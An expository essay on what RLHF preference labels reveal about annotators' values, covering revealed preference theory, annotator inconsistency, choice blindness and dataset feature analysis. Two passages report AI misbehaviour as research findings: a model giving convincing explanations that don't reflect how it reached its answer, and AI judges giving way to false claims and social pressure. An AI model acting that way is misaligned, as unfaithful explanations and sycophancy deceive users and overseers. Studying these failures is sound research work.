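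Nothing in the first five labels favours any one of these answers. To see why, suppose a reward model scores a response by adding up its honesty, harmlessness and politeness, with a weight on each:

$$r=w_1\cdot\text{honesty}+w_2\cdot\text{harmlessness}+w_3\cdot\text{politeness}.$$

If the chosen response in all five pairs leads by one point on each quality, the gap between the two scores is always $w_1+w_2+w_3$, and the loss depends only on that sum. Weights of (3, 0, 0) describe Ruth, (0, 3, 0) Omar and (0, 0, 3) Petra. All three give a loss of 0.05, and their losses would still be equal after another five thousand pairs of the same kind.

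The trained model's weights still depend on details of training that have nothing to do with the annotators' reasons. If the weights start at zero, each pair raises all of them equally, and the model learns an even compromise that none of the three people believes in. If politeness is easier for the network to detect, so that it registers as a difference of two points instead of one, its weight grows twice as fast. The model then strongly prefers the gracious evasion in the sixth case, because that answer is two points ahead on politeness and one point behind on honesty or harmlessness.

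### Sen on commitment

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen described a version of this problem long before anyone trained a language model on comparisons. He was criticising the revealed preference approach, in which anyone who takes $x$ and leaves $y$ has by definition "revealed" a preference for $x$, and their utility is a set of numbers that ranks $x$ above $y$. Sen pointed out that anyone with consistent choices will then appear to be maximising their own utility, whether they are an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. Because the approach defines preference and utility by choices alone, it cannot distinguish between these motives.

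Later in the essay, Sen distinguishes two ways of caring about other people, in a passage that *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) reproduces. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, that is sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel any worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. Commitment breaks the link between what people choose and what makes them better off. Sen concludes that observing choices can't show how important commitment is, and that we also need evidence from sources such as "introspection and discussion".

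Commitment is hardest to spot when it leads people to the choice that also suits them best. *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (Peacock, 2019) shows that Sen used two definitions of commitment. The narrower one covers acts that people expect to leave them worse off than an alternative would. The wider one adds choices that happen to suit the person best, so long as this isn't their reason for making them. Sen's test is to ask whether the person would have made the same choice if it hadn't suited them best. Peacock concludes that a choice is committed because of the reason behind it, and that it can have any effect on the chooser's welfare.

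Ruth's first five labels fit the wider definition. She chose the honest option because it was honest, but it was also the pleasant one. She would have given the same labels if she had only wanted the pleasant option.

Sen also suggested that moral judgement might need a ranking of rankings. Petra could rank responses by tone and still think Ruth's way of ranking them is better. That opinion may be better evidence of Petra's morals than any of her labels, but it would affect her labels only if she acted on it.

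### The dispute over revealed preference

The debate over revealed preference continued after Sen's criticism. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, distinguishes three meanings of the term. The first is a research programme that Paul Samuelson began in 1938 to rid economics of utility, which nobody could measure, but which produced tools for deriving utility functions from observed choices and using them to predict new ones. The second is the view, held by some economists, that choices are the only evidence economics should use. The third, and most disputed, is the claim that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choices.

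Fitting a reward model resembles the research programme, but a developer can use the tools without believing that choices are the only evidence or that a preference is just a pattern of clicks.

The best-known objection to the disputed version is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In Beck's example, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. Anyone who inferred that Sam likes wasabi would be bad at predicting what Sam will eat next. Similarly, Omar might choose the truthful response too if he thought a neighbour was bound to tell the mother everything, even though his values hadn't changed. So people with different values can give the same label, and two people may label differently even if they share the same values. Another objection is that if a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices, it can't cause those choices.

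Both objections have answers. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts that economists must consider people's beliefs when describing their options, but argues that preferences themselves can remain behavioural. Vredenburgh's *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2020) argues that the complaint about causes relies on a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject. Beck replies to Thoma that we can't tell which beliefs belong in the description of a person's options without knowing what motivates that person.

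The behaviourist is right that, in training, a developer would have little practical reason to care which of two motives an annotator had if both produced the same choice in every possible case. But nobody observes every possible case. Beck discusses an example, from another of Thoma's papers, of someone who drinks coffee for the taste but switches to tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. An economist who saw this person only on days without meetings would conclude that they always prefer coffee, and every observation would be consistent with that conclusion. Similarly, Ruth, Omar and Petra's first five pairs don't include a case where their different motives would lead to different choices.

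### A limit or a weight

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a "thin" concept because it conveys that one option is better than another but not how. "Thick" concepts, such as beauty or health, describe a thing as well as evaluate it, and applying them takes reasoning. To judge whether a response is helpful, for instance, a person must estimate what the user is trying to do. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review that builds on this critique, observes that researchers often pursue value alignment without specifying what they mean by human values.

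Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three steps. People evaluate the options by each of their values, weigh the results against each other where they can, and then decide. A preference pair records only the decision. Ruth, Omar and Petra differ in the first step, but people who share a value can still differ in the second. For example, Ruth treats honesty as a limit, while someone else might give it heavy weight but accept a lie if it did enough good.

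It would be wrong to say that a single score can't represent a limit like Ruth's. Suppose that $h$ is 1 for an honest response and 0 for a dishonest one, and that $c$ rates how comforting the response is from 0 to 10. The score

$$r=11h+c$$

puts every honest response above every dishonest one, since the worst honest response gets 11 and the best dishonest one gets 10. Within each group, it ranks responses by comfort. This is exactly the order Ruth wants. A similar score exists for any strict order over a finite set of responses, and there are only finitely many texts below a given length.

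Training, however, has to learn the score from labels and then apply it to new responses. Suppose Ruth labels two kinds of pair. When both responses are honest and one is a point more comforting, she picks the more comforting one. When a lie is three points more comforting than the truth, she picks the truth. The score $w_h h+w_c c$ orders all these pairs correctly as long as $w_c$ is positive and $w_h$ is more than three times as large. With enough training, the ratio $w_h/w_c$ approaches 4, because gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss moves towards the weights that make the smallest score gap between winner and loser as large as possible relative to the size of the weights.

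A model with that ratio will prefer a lie that is five points more comforting than the truth, which Ruth never would. But an annotator who would accept a lie for five points of comfort, though not for three, would have given the same labels as Ruth. The model fits the data perfectly, yet it treats Ruth's flat rule against lying as a tradeoff between honesty and comfort. A large neural network isn't restricted to weighted sums, so it could learn the flat rule instead, but these labels don't favor that rule over the tradeoff.

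The word "limit" can mean either of two things that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention: strict priority, where one value matters infinitely more than another, or a constraint, where a value must stay within a certain range while the person maximises the others. Faced with two lies, Ruth would pick the less dishonest one if she gave honesty strict priority, but would want to reject both if she treated it as a constraint. An annotation form that makes her choose one can hide this difference, and the difference can't be recovered from the scores because they have no zero point separating acceptable responses from unacceptable ones.

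### Goods that a person cannot rank

An annotator may have no ranking to report. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may find neither option better, yet not find them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and cite experiments in which people had such gaps. The use of a single utility function rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which assumes that there are no such gaps. Lambert says that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold in RLHF.

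Suppose an annotator can't rank the truthful answer to the bereaved man against the merciful lie, and picks each half the time. A reward model gives the two responses equal scores, as though the annotator thought them equally good. To test whether they are equal to the annotator, someone improves the lie slightly by adding a suggestion that the man spend the evening with his mother. The annotator picks the improved lie over the original 95% of the time. If the truth and the original lie had been equal in value, the annotator should also have favored the improved lie over the truth. But the annotator still can't rank the two, and still picks the truth half the time.

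No set of scores can reproduce these choices. If the dataset compares each pair equally often, the best fit places the truth midway between the two lies. It predicts that the truth beats the original lie 66% of the time and loses to the improved one 66% of the time, although the annotator leaned neither way. A researcher who compared all three responses many times could notice the misfit and suspect a gap. Most datasets have only one judgement per pair, so the misfit would look like noise.

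In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) goes further and argues that there may be no right weights to find. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, mercy and honesty have no common measure. On this view, when a reward model combines these values into one score, there is no correct trade-off for it to estimate.

The standard engineering answer is to keep a separate score for each value and discard only those responses that another response beats on some value and at least matches on the rest. Spizzirri agrees that this represents conflicting values better. However, a model still has to write one response, so someone must weight the scores, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time. People face the same problem. The bereaved man also has to say something to his mother, and he may do so decently without a common measure of honesty and mercy.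 Spizzirri more or less concedes this when he says that his own proposal, a system that keeps revising its values through interaction with people, would only live with the conflict, as humans do. His argument also depends on Berlin's view, which is contested in philosophy.

### From what people choose to what they ought to choose

Spizzirri's other argument about preference data draws on David Hume, who observed that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. A label is a fact about what someone clicked. The same click might express a deep ethical commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to steer the model's future behaviour. Spizzirri concludes that no amount of behavioural data can resolve this ambiguity.

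This treats two problems as one. Whether Ruth chose out of commitment or on a whim is a question of fact. It may be hard to answer, but there is relevant evidence, including how she labels the sixth case. Hume's gap between facts and values comes up afterwards. Even if everyone agrees that Ruth is committed to honesty and Omar to preventing harm, that doesn't settle what the man should tell his mother, or whether a model should be more like Ruth or Omar. Better data can help identify people's motives, but only a moral argument or a decision can settle what to do.

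Spizzirri considers the reply that objective moral truths exist and that people's choices might track them. He answers that theories of these truths disagree radically, and that nobody would know when a model had found the right one. That seems fair, but any method of giving a model values faces this problem, including writing the values down. He points out that an instruction to be helpful and harmless states a conflict without resolving it. An instruction to be honest and kind would likewise leave the conflict in the bereaved man's case unresolved.

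His conclusion is also narrower than the paper's title might suggest. He says that RLHF makes systems more helpful, less harmful and more honest, and that a fixed set of learned values is often adequate for a tool with a limited task and outside monitoring. He thinks fixed values are not enough for autonomous systems whose abilities keep growing.

### How much better evidence would help

The sixth case counters much of this. A single ranking of three responses distinguished Ruth, Omar and Petra, so comparisons can reveal a great deal if someone chooses them to set values against each other. If a researcher can list the candidate rules in advance, each well-chosen pair may eliminate half of them, so ten pairs could distinguish up to 1,024 rules if the annotators made no mistakes. The mathematics of comparison allows such pairs, though the datasets may or may not contain them.

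The difficulty is that the same choices can also fit rules that nobody listed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The obvious explanation is that this person likes apples more, but if utility functions can take any form, a function that gives a value of one to exactly that sequence of purchases fits equally well. Likewise, after the sixth case, Ruth's rule might be never to deceive anyone, never to deceive a relative, or never to deceive unless a life is at stake, and testing each possibility requires another pair.

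Nobody could have written some of those pairs in time. Spizzirri gives the example of a model trained to be transparent at a stage when transparency means explaining itself clearly. Later, the model becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. The old labels don't distinguish these explanations from faithful ones.

Some differences in motive also can't be detected with any choice of texts. A fourth annotator who always picks the honest response because lies make her queasy would agree with Ruth about every pair. Sen's test could tell them apart, but it requires changing the annotator's situation, which a preference pair can't do.

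Background knowledge helps with the unlisted rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that language models, by imitating human text, seem to learn how evaluative words relate to one another and may approximate the meaning of many of them. A pretrained model therefore needn't treat all possible rules as equally plausible. People often say that one should never deceive anyone, and hardly ever that one should never deceive people who ask about phones. Such knowledge helps a lot in ruling out absurd explanations like the one about the fruit. It helps much less in distinguishing Ruth's reason from Omar's or Petra's, because all three are common in human writing. A model could learn all three reasons perfectly and still be unable to tell which one led to a given label.

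Another objection is that people can't see one another's motives directly either, yet they mostly manage to infer them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend a formal version of this, proposing that an AI system should assume people make sensible use of limited time and attention. It could then infer goals even from failed plans and mistaken reasoning, and give more weight to choices that followed longer thought. Some assumption of this kind is necessary. The paper cites a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to rule out the possibility that people systematically choose what they want least.

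People can infer their friends' motives, but they have more to go on than their friends' choices. A friend of Ruth's would have heard her argue about white lies, and perhaps seen her own up to something when doing so was to her disadvantage. Sen made this point when he said that revealed preference presumes "too little", since choices are not the only source of information about people's preferences. A preference pair usually leaves out the other sources, although a developer could recover some of that information by asking annotators to explain their labels. The explanations wouldn't be fully reliable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention psychological theories on which the reasons people give justify their actions without having caused them. Even so, one candid sentence from each annotator about the story, the blood thinner or the dog would have revealed a difference that five thousand more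 such pairs could not.

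## Do annotators' choices express values they hold?

Ruth, Omar and Petra each had a different reason for their choices, but real annotators may not have one. Someone who has never thought about what to tell a grieving mother still has to pick a response, and the dataset records that choice in the same way as one made for a reason.

Reward modelling therefore relies on an assumption about measurement. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) split it into three parts: the annotator has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling many answers recovers the true signal. Much recent research concerns the third part, including what to do when people have stable disagreements, but Ghafouri's team examines the first two. They think the assumption is reasonable when one response is clearly better, but much less safe when the choice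 depends on values.

### Answers without settled preferences

Survey researchers have studied this problem since the 1960s. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Such an answer is called a non-attitude. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results change a lot when "I don't know" is an option. An annotator who has to score a chatbot's reply to "Hello" may also have no opinion about it.

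In other cases people form a preference only when someone asks. The psychologist Paul Slovic described these constructed preferences in 1995. People build them from whatever stands out in the question, which is why a treatment attracts more support when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who twice scored the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, giving it 87 out of 100 one time and 54 the other. Someone could reasonably find the answer balanced one day and evasive the next.

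A constructed preference may still be a good guide to someone's values. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about who should receive a donated kidney. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count. Their later views may well have been more considered, but labels collected before that question would have recorded the views they gave up.

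An annotator can also have a firm preference about something other than what the developer meant. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. If annotators were asked to choose the most helpful answer to the daughter whose father has dementia, one might choose an explanation of memory loss, another some words of comfort, and a third a sentence she can say to him tonight. Each might make the same choice next week, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal that they interpret "helpful" differently, but interviews might. A developer can fix an ambiguous instruction by rewriting it, but should respond differently to a real difference in values.

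### Evidence from repeated ratings

Ghafouri's team looked for unstable answers in two existing datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, saw up to four models' responses and scored each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 user prompts for harm from 0 to 100. Many of the prompts were included because they were borderline, and participants saw them without any model's response.

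The researchers searched for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). For PRISM, they also report a median inconsistency rate of 56% per annotator, apparently from a much larger pool of pairs.

These rates probably overstate how inconsistent annotators are. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses, so in more than half the pairs the annotator was scoring two different texts. The 673 pairs in PluriHarms come from just seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. In four of the seven, the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. According to their appendix, 106 of the 240 inconsistencies came from people who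 agreed and rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

The other three pairs each contained the same request in different words. People's two scores for a pair differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time, and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the reworded version referred to maximising power output, which a layperson might take for ordinary engineering.

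The strictest test used 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person gave the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers sorted these cases into four types.

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model | 87, 54 |
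| Measurement artifact, such as misreading | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person | 63, 85 |

The percentages describe only scores that changed, so they don't mean that 57% of annotations are non-attitudes. The sorting also depended partly on whether the researchers thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Greetings were therefore almost certain to count as non-attitudes, and all 18 cases of greetings and similar pleasantries did. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the researchers classed three of those as constructed preferences and one as unsettled. The study therefore provides evidence that people give arbitrary scores to small talk, but very little evidence about moral judgements.

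Even the "Hello" scores may be explained by the other responses on the screen. Participants saw several at once, so the same greeting could have looked excellent beside three refusals and poor beside three warmer greetings. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that the slider adds noise to each person's scores. Choosing between two items may be easier than scoring them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators agreed with one another more when they compared items than when they scored them one at a time. Rates of inconsistency in scores therefore can't be applied directly to the pairwise choices RLHF usually relies on.

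Ghafouri's team also reports that removing the more inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so if inconsistency is noise, it biases the results towards leniency.

However, the researchers used "inconsistent" in a different sense here, comparing how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much a random selection of that person's ratings varied. Someone who rates every self-harm prompt near 100 therefore counts as more consistent than someone who distinguishes requests for methods from questions about warning signs, even though Li's team built the dataset to include such gradations. This may partly explain why the "consistent" annotators looked stricter.

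The 18.6% is also hard to reconstruct. In the appendix, the researchers simulate verdicts by five annotators on each of 150 prompts. Drawing only on the more consistent half of annotators reverses 17 verdicts (11%), and drawing only on the less consistent half reverses 11. Together these come to 18.7%, so the 18.6% may combine them. The researchers did not retrain a reward model, and they say it remains an open question whether filtering annotators this way would improve one.

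### Do people make the same choice twice?

A few studies have asked people to repeat pairwise choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The sample is tiny, but the task is close to ordinary annotation.

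The best evidence on moral choices comes from studies about hypothetical kidney patients. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked 82 people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session. People made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on the three pairs that almost everyone agreed about, and 86–88% of the time on the three that divided participants. The lowest possible figure is 50%. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

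These results suggest that inconsistent annotators are not simply inattentive. Boerstler's participants wavered on the hard pairs but were almost perfectly consistent on the easy ones in the same sessions. They had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time, so misclicks explain little. Keswani's team excluded people who failed attention checks and found that those who took longer to decide were less stable, the opposite of what haste would produce. Inattention still matters in ordinary annotation. For example, the person who gave 47 to a reply that only repeated the question probably hadn't read it.

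The measurement assumption therefore holds well for clear judgements, including moral ones. On contested moral questions, most people lean one way, which Converse did not find for many political questions, but any single answer has perhaps a one-in-seven chance of differing from their usual one. The label doesn't show why an answer changed. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients over time, while others seemed to vary at random. Relying on fewer facts might result from reflection or from fatigue, and a developer would presumably want to keep only the changes that came from reflection.

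### Explaining a choice one didn't make

In a 2005 psychology experiment, people chose between photographs of two faces. The researchers then secretly swapped the photographs and asked people to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many confidently explained a choice they hadn't made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran the same kind of test on preference annotation.

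Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. After some choices, workers saw the response they had selected on a new page, with a prompt to explain why it was better. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, with a heading identifying it as their choice. Workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. One worker had chosen an answer that explained the name "morning star" by reference to the planet Venus. The worker then saw the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and praised its "specific and accurate information".

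The experiment gives reason to doubt that annotators' explanations reveal their values. In 42 of the 200 cases, the explanation drew on the swapped response and so defended a choice the person hadn't made. In 69 it matched the response they had really chosen, and in 71 it was too vague to tell. The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because the workers had chosen before the swap took place and, with only one response on the page, had to remember what they had read.

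Wu ran a similar test on 15 AI judges, mostly small or older models by late-2026 standards. Each model chose a response and explained why, and Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Their explanations were still in the conversation, which made the error easy to catch. When Wu had the models choose without explaining, four accepted the false claim significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1 going from 1.5% to 52%.

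Social pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu described the model's choice correctly but said the other response was much better and urged it to reconsider, the median model switched 91% of the time. This figure covers 13 models because a coding error spoiled the test for two others. Models that label training data usually answer once, without being challenged, so the result is of little use for estimating how many of their labels are wrong. But it suggests that replacing people with models won't guarantee firmer preferences.

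### Does the noise average out?

Labelling errors can damage a reward model, although a common defence of preference data is that individual errors cancel out over many thousands of labels. Wu tested how much error reward models can tolerate by reversing set proportions of the labels in HH-RLHF at random before training, separately from the swaps in the human experiment. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and about 33% for one with 2 billion. Accuracy changed little, falling for the smaller model by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the damage.

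The Bradley–Terry model predicts roughly this pattern. If A beats B in 73% of comparisons and someone reverses a random 10% of the labels, A still wins 68%. The score gap shrinks from 1 to 0.77, but A stays ahead, as it would at any rate of random reversal below one half. Noise averages out to this extent, and *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, provides some support. It repeatedly split its data into random halves and found that the preferences estimated from the two halves agreed closely, with a reliability of about 0.97.

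Averaging doesn't remove the effect of something irrelevant that pushes most people the same way. In PluriHarms, the average harm rating across about 90 people was 80 for one wording of the reactor request and 65 for the other. If the two requests are equivalent, adding more annotators would only give a more precise estimate of the wording's effect. Comparing random halves of the data wouldn't expose the problem, because both halves would share it. For the other two equivalent pairs, the averages differed by only about a point, so the individual differences did cancel out.

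Random choices can also distort the balance between values. Suppose 88% of annotators with a view on honesty prefer the more honest of two responses, and 88% of those with a view on clarity prefer the clearer one. All annotators have a view on clarity, but half have none on honesty in the case at hand and pick at random. The more honest response then wins only 69% of the time, which gives a score gap of 0.8, compared with 2 for clarity. The reward model would weight clarity two and a half times as heavily as honesty, even though annotators with a view favor each at the same rate.

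Labeling errors may do the most harm on pairs with similar scores. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, the smaller reward model ranked 40% of test pairs differently, compared with 20% when the same number of labels were reversed at random. But annotators without preferences would reverse fewer labels than Wu did, because picking at random reverses only about half of them.

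Another reply is that an annotator who picks A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and that a model should learn it. Ghafouri and colleagues agree when the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently on different occasions. But such variation is hard to distinguish from having no preference at all. Ignoring ties, we would expect the 68% agreement after three days if people picked their favourite response 80% of the time on every pair, but also if they had firm preferences on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. Distinguishing the two cases would take at least four rounds, because with three, all the answers would match 52% of the time in either case. Even if the weak preference is real, it may not stay weak in the model, since training with a small $\beta$ greatly exaggerates it.

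Developers could find out more by repeating some items. Ghafouri's team estimates that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation job would cost another $250. Developers could also let annotators say that they have no preference. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, included an "I don't know" option in all six of the feedback interfaces they tested. None of the nine learning methods they reviewed could represent that answer, so their own system discarded it. Such checks would catch many non-attitudes, but Petra would pass them all by choosing the more polite response every time.

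## What do the preference datasets record?

A label can express an annotator's values only where the two responses differ on those values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one about how healing takes time. If both responses in every pair are secular, devout and atheist annotators can label the whole dataset without expressing a view about religion.

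*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) distinguishes measurable preferences from expressed ones. A measurable preference is a difference between the paired responses in a dataset, so annotators' choices could reveal whether they favor one side of it. An expressed preference is a difference that predicts which response annotators chose. For example, in about 14% of the pairs in Community Alignment, a dataset from Zhang's team, the responses differ in whether they recommend minimalist, budget-friendly choices. On average, this difference has no effect on which response annotators chose, so the preference is measurable, but annotators as a group didn't express one.

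Measurable preferences depend only on the prompts and the responses. A developer can therefore check them before paying for a single label.

### Who wrote, who answered and who chose

Four public datasets come up repeatedly in this research, and they differ in almost everything except the format.

| Dataset | People choosing | Source of the responses | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 crowdworkers, 28 of whom supplied most of the labels | Anthropic's own early models | 169,352 comparisons, all in English |
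| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | 21 models, each answering independently | 27,172 comparisons, 99% in English |
| LMArena | Visitors to a public website, voting on replies to their own requests | Pairs of anonymous models | Two releases of roughly 100,000 and 140,000 votes |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Mostly one model, prompted for diverse values | 233,319 comparisons, 66% not in English |

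HH-RLHF doesn't show which worker made which choice, so nobody can check whether one person's labels follow a pattern. PRISM does, but its median participant supplied only 19 comparisons, while the median in Community Alignment was 67. Community Alignment is also the only one of these three in which many people judged the same responses, with at least ten annotators labelling each of 2,582 prompts. Annotators wrote down the reasons for their choices in 44% of its comparisons.

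### From pairs to named features

A researcher who suspects that annotators like long or polite answers can count words or polite phrases and check whether annotators preferred the answers with more of them. This can miss anything the researcher didn't think of. Movva and colleagues instead used a three-step method to get a list of differences between answers from the data itself.

The method first uses an OpenAI model to turn each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's gives $e_\Delta=e_A-e_B$, which contains information about how the two differ, but not in a form people can read. A sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild $e_\Delta$ from 32 numbers, called features, of which on average only four may be non-zero for any pair. A feature is positive if response A has more of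 something, negative if B does, and zero if the pair doesn't differ in that way. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to study the internal workings of language models, but here the input comes only from the text of the responses. The autoencoder is trained without the preference labels.

To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and writes a short description of what sets the responses apart, such as "mentions environmental sustainability". It does this five times with different pairs. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits each description better. The researchers keep the description that correlates best with the feature, and drop the feature if even that correlation isn't significant. In a typical dataset, about 20 of the 32 features were kept. The correlations averaged only 0.33, so the descriptions are a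 rough guide to the features, and the researchers recommend reading the underlying pairs.

The last step brings in the labels. For each feature $z_j$, a logistic regression estimates

$$P(A\text{ wins})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta),$$

where $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. The form is close to the Bradley–Terry model, with a named feature and length in place of an unexplained score. Including length matters because annotators often favour longer answers, and many other qualities come with length. The researchers convert $\beta_j$ into a change in win rate: how many percentage points a response gains or loses by having the feature, at a given length. These are correlations. If annotators like responses with headings, they may really like the kind of answer that tends to have headings.

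### How much do the features explain?

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing non-English text and questions with objectively correct answers. For five of them, they report how well all the features together predict the labels, measured by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.672. A reward model fine-tuned on the same data, which can use anything in the text but isn't interpretable, averaged 0.766. A few features per pair therefore account for about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

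Results for individual datasets vary widely around the average. On LMArena the features nearly match the reward model (0.700 against 0.716), but on HH-RLHF they reach only 0.587 against 0.789. A list of the preferences expressed in HH-RLHF therefore leaves out most of what predicts its workers' choices.

One likely reason is that the autoencoder isn't given the prompt. A refusal is a good answer to a request for help with a robbery but not to a request for a recipe. When the researchers let a simpler predictor combine information about the prompt and the response, its AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, but the same change hardly helped on average across datasets.

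Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found something similar with hand-picked features. They trained ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF, and none reached an AUC of 0.74 from text alone. Adding each response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it resembled the prompt raised the best AUC to 0.84. Each feature mattered mostly in combination with others. A program can compute all four from the text, so the models had failed to extract information that was already available to them.

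A feature can predict people's labels without being the reason for them. The researchers took 5,000 comparisons from Community Alignment with written explanations and used a language model to check whether any of the pair's four active features matched the explanation. At least one did in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four features chosen at random from the inactive ones. This is decent evidence that the method finds things annotators notice. But the check ignored direction, so an annotator who liked a discussion of AI would count as matching the feature "does not discuss AI". The explanations are also imperfect evidence of people's reasons, because the workers in Wu's experiment readily defended choices they hadn't made.

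### Datasets that disagree

Many of the strongest expressed preferences are about form. In Community Alignment, writing a response as prose instead of a list lowers its win rate by 48 points, a larger drop than for any other feature in that dataset. Several datasets also contain preferences about what a model should be willing to do, and these preferences conflict.

| Dataset | A response that… | Change in win rate (points) |
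|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | avoids sexual descriptions or roleplay | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| PRISM | won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | asserts a definite opinion | −8 |

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so these features aren't exact opposites of one another. To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues also had one language model check 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets for the same twelve features. Several of these features help a response in some datasets and hurt it in others. Flippant jokes help on LMArena and on Reddit, where the labels come from upvotes, but hurt in HH-RLHF. Emphasising harms and negative consequences helps on Reddit but hurts in Community Alignment.

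The person voting on LMArena usually wrote the request and wants it fulfilled, while many of Anthropic's crowdworkers were comparing responses specifically for harmlessness. The same person might well vote against a refusal in the first setting and for one in the second, so the conflict between the datasets doesn't show that LMArena's visitors value safety less than the crowdworkers did. The datasets differ in people, prompts and task, and the labels aren't enough to determine which of these caused the conflict. Developers often mix such datasets, in which case the model trains on conflicting labels without any information about why they differ.

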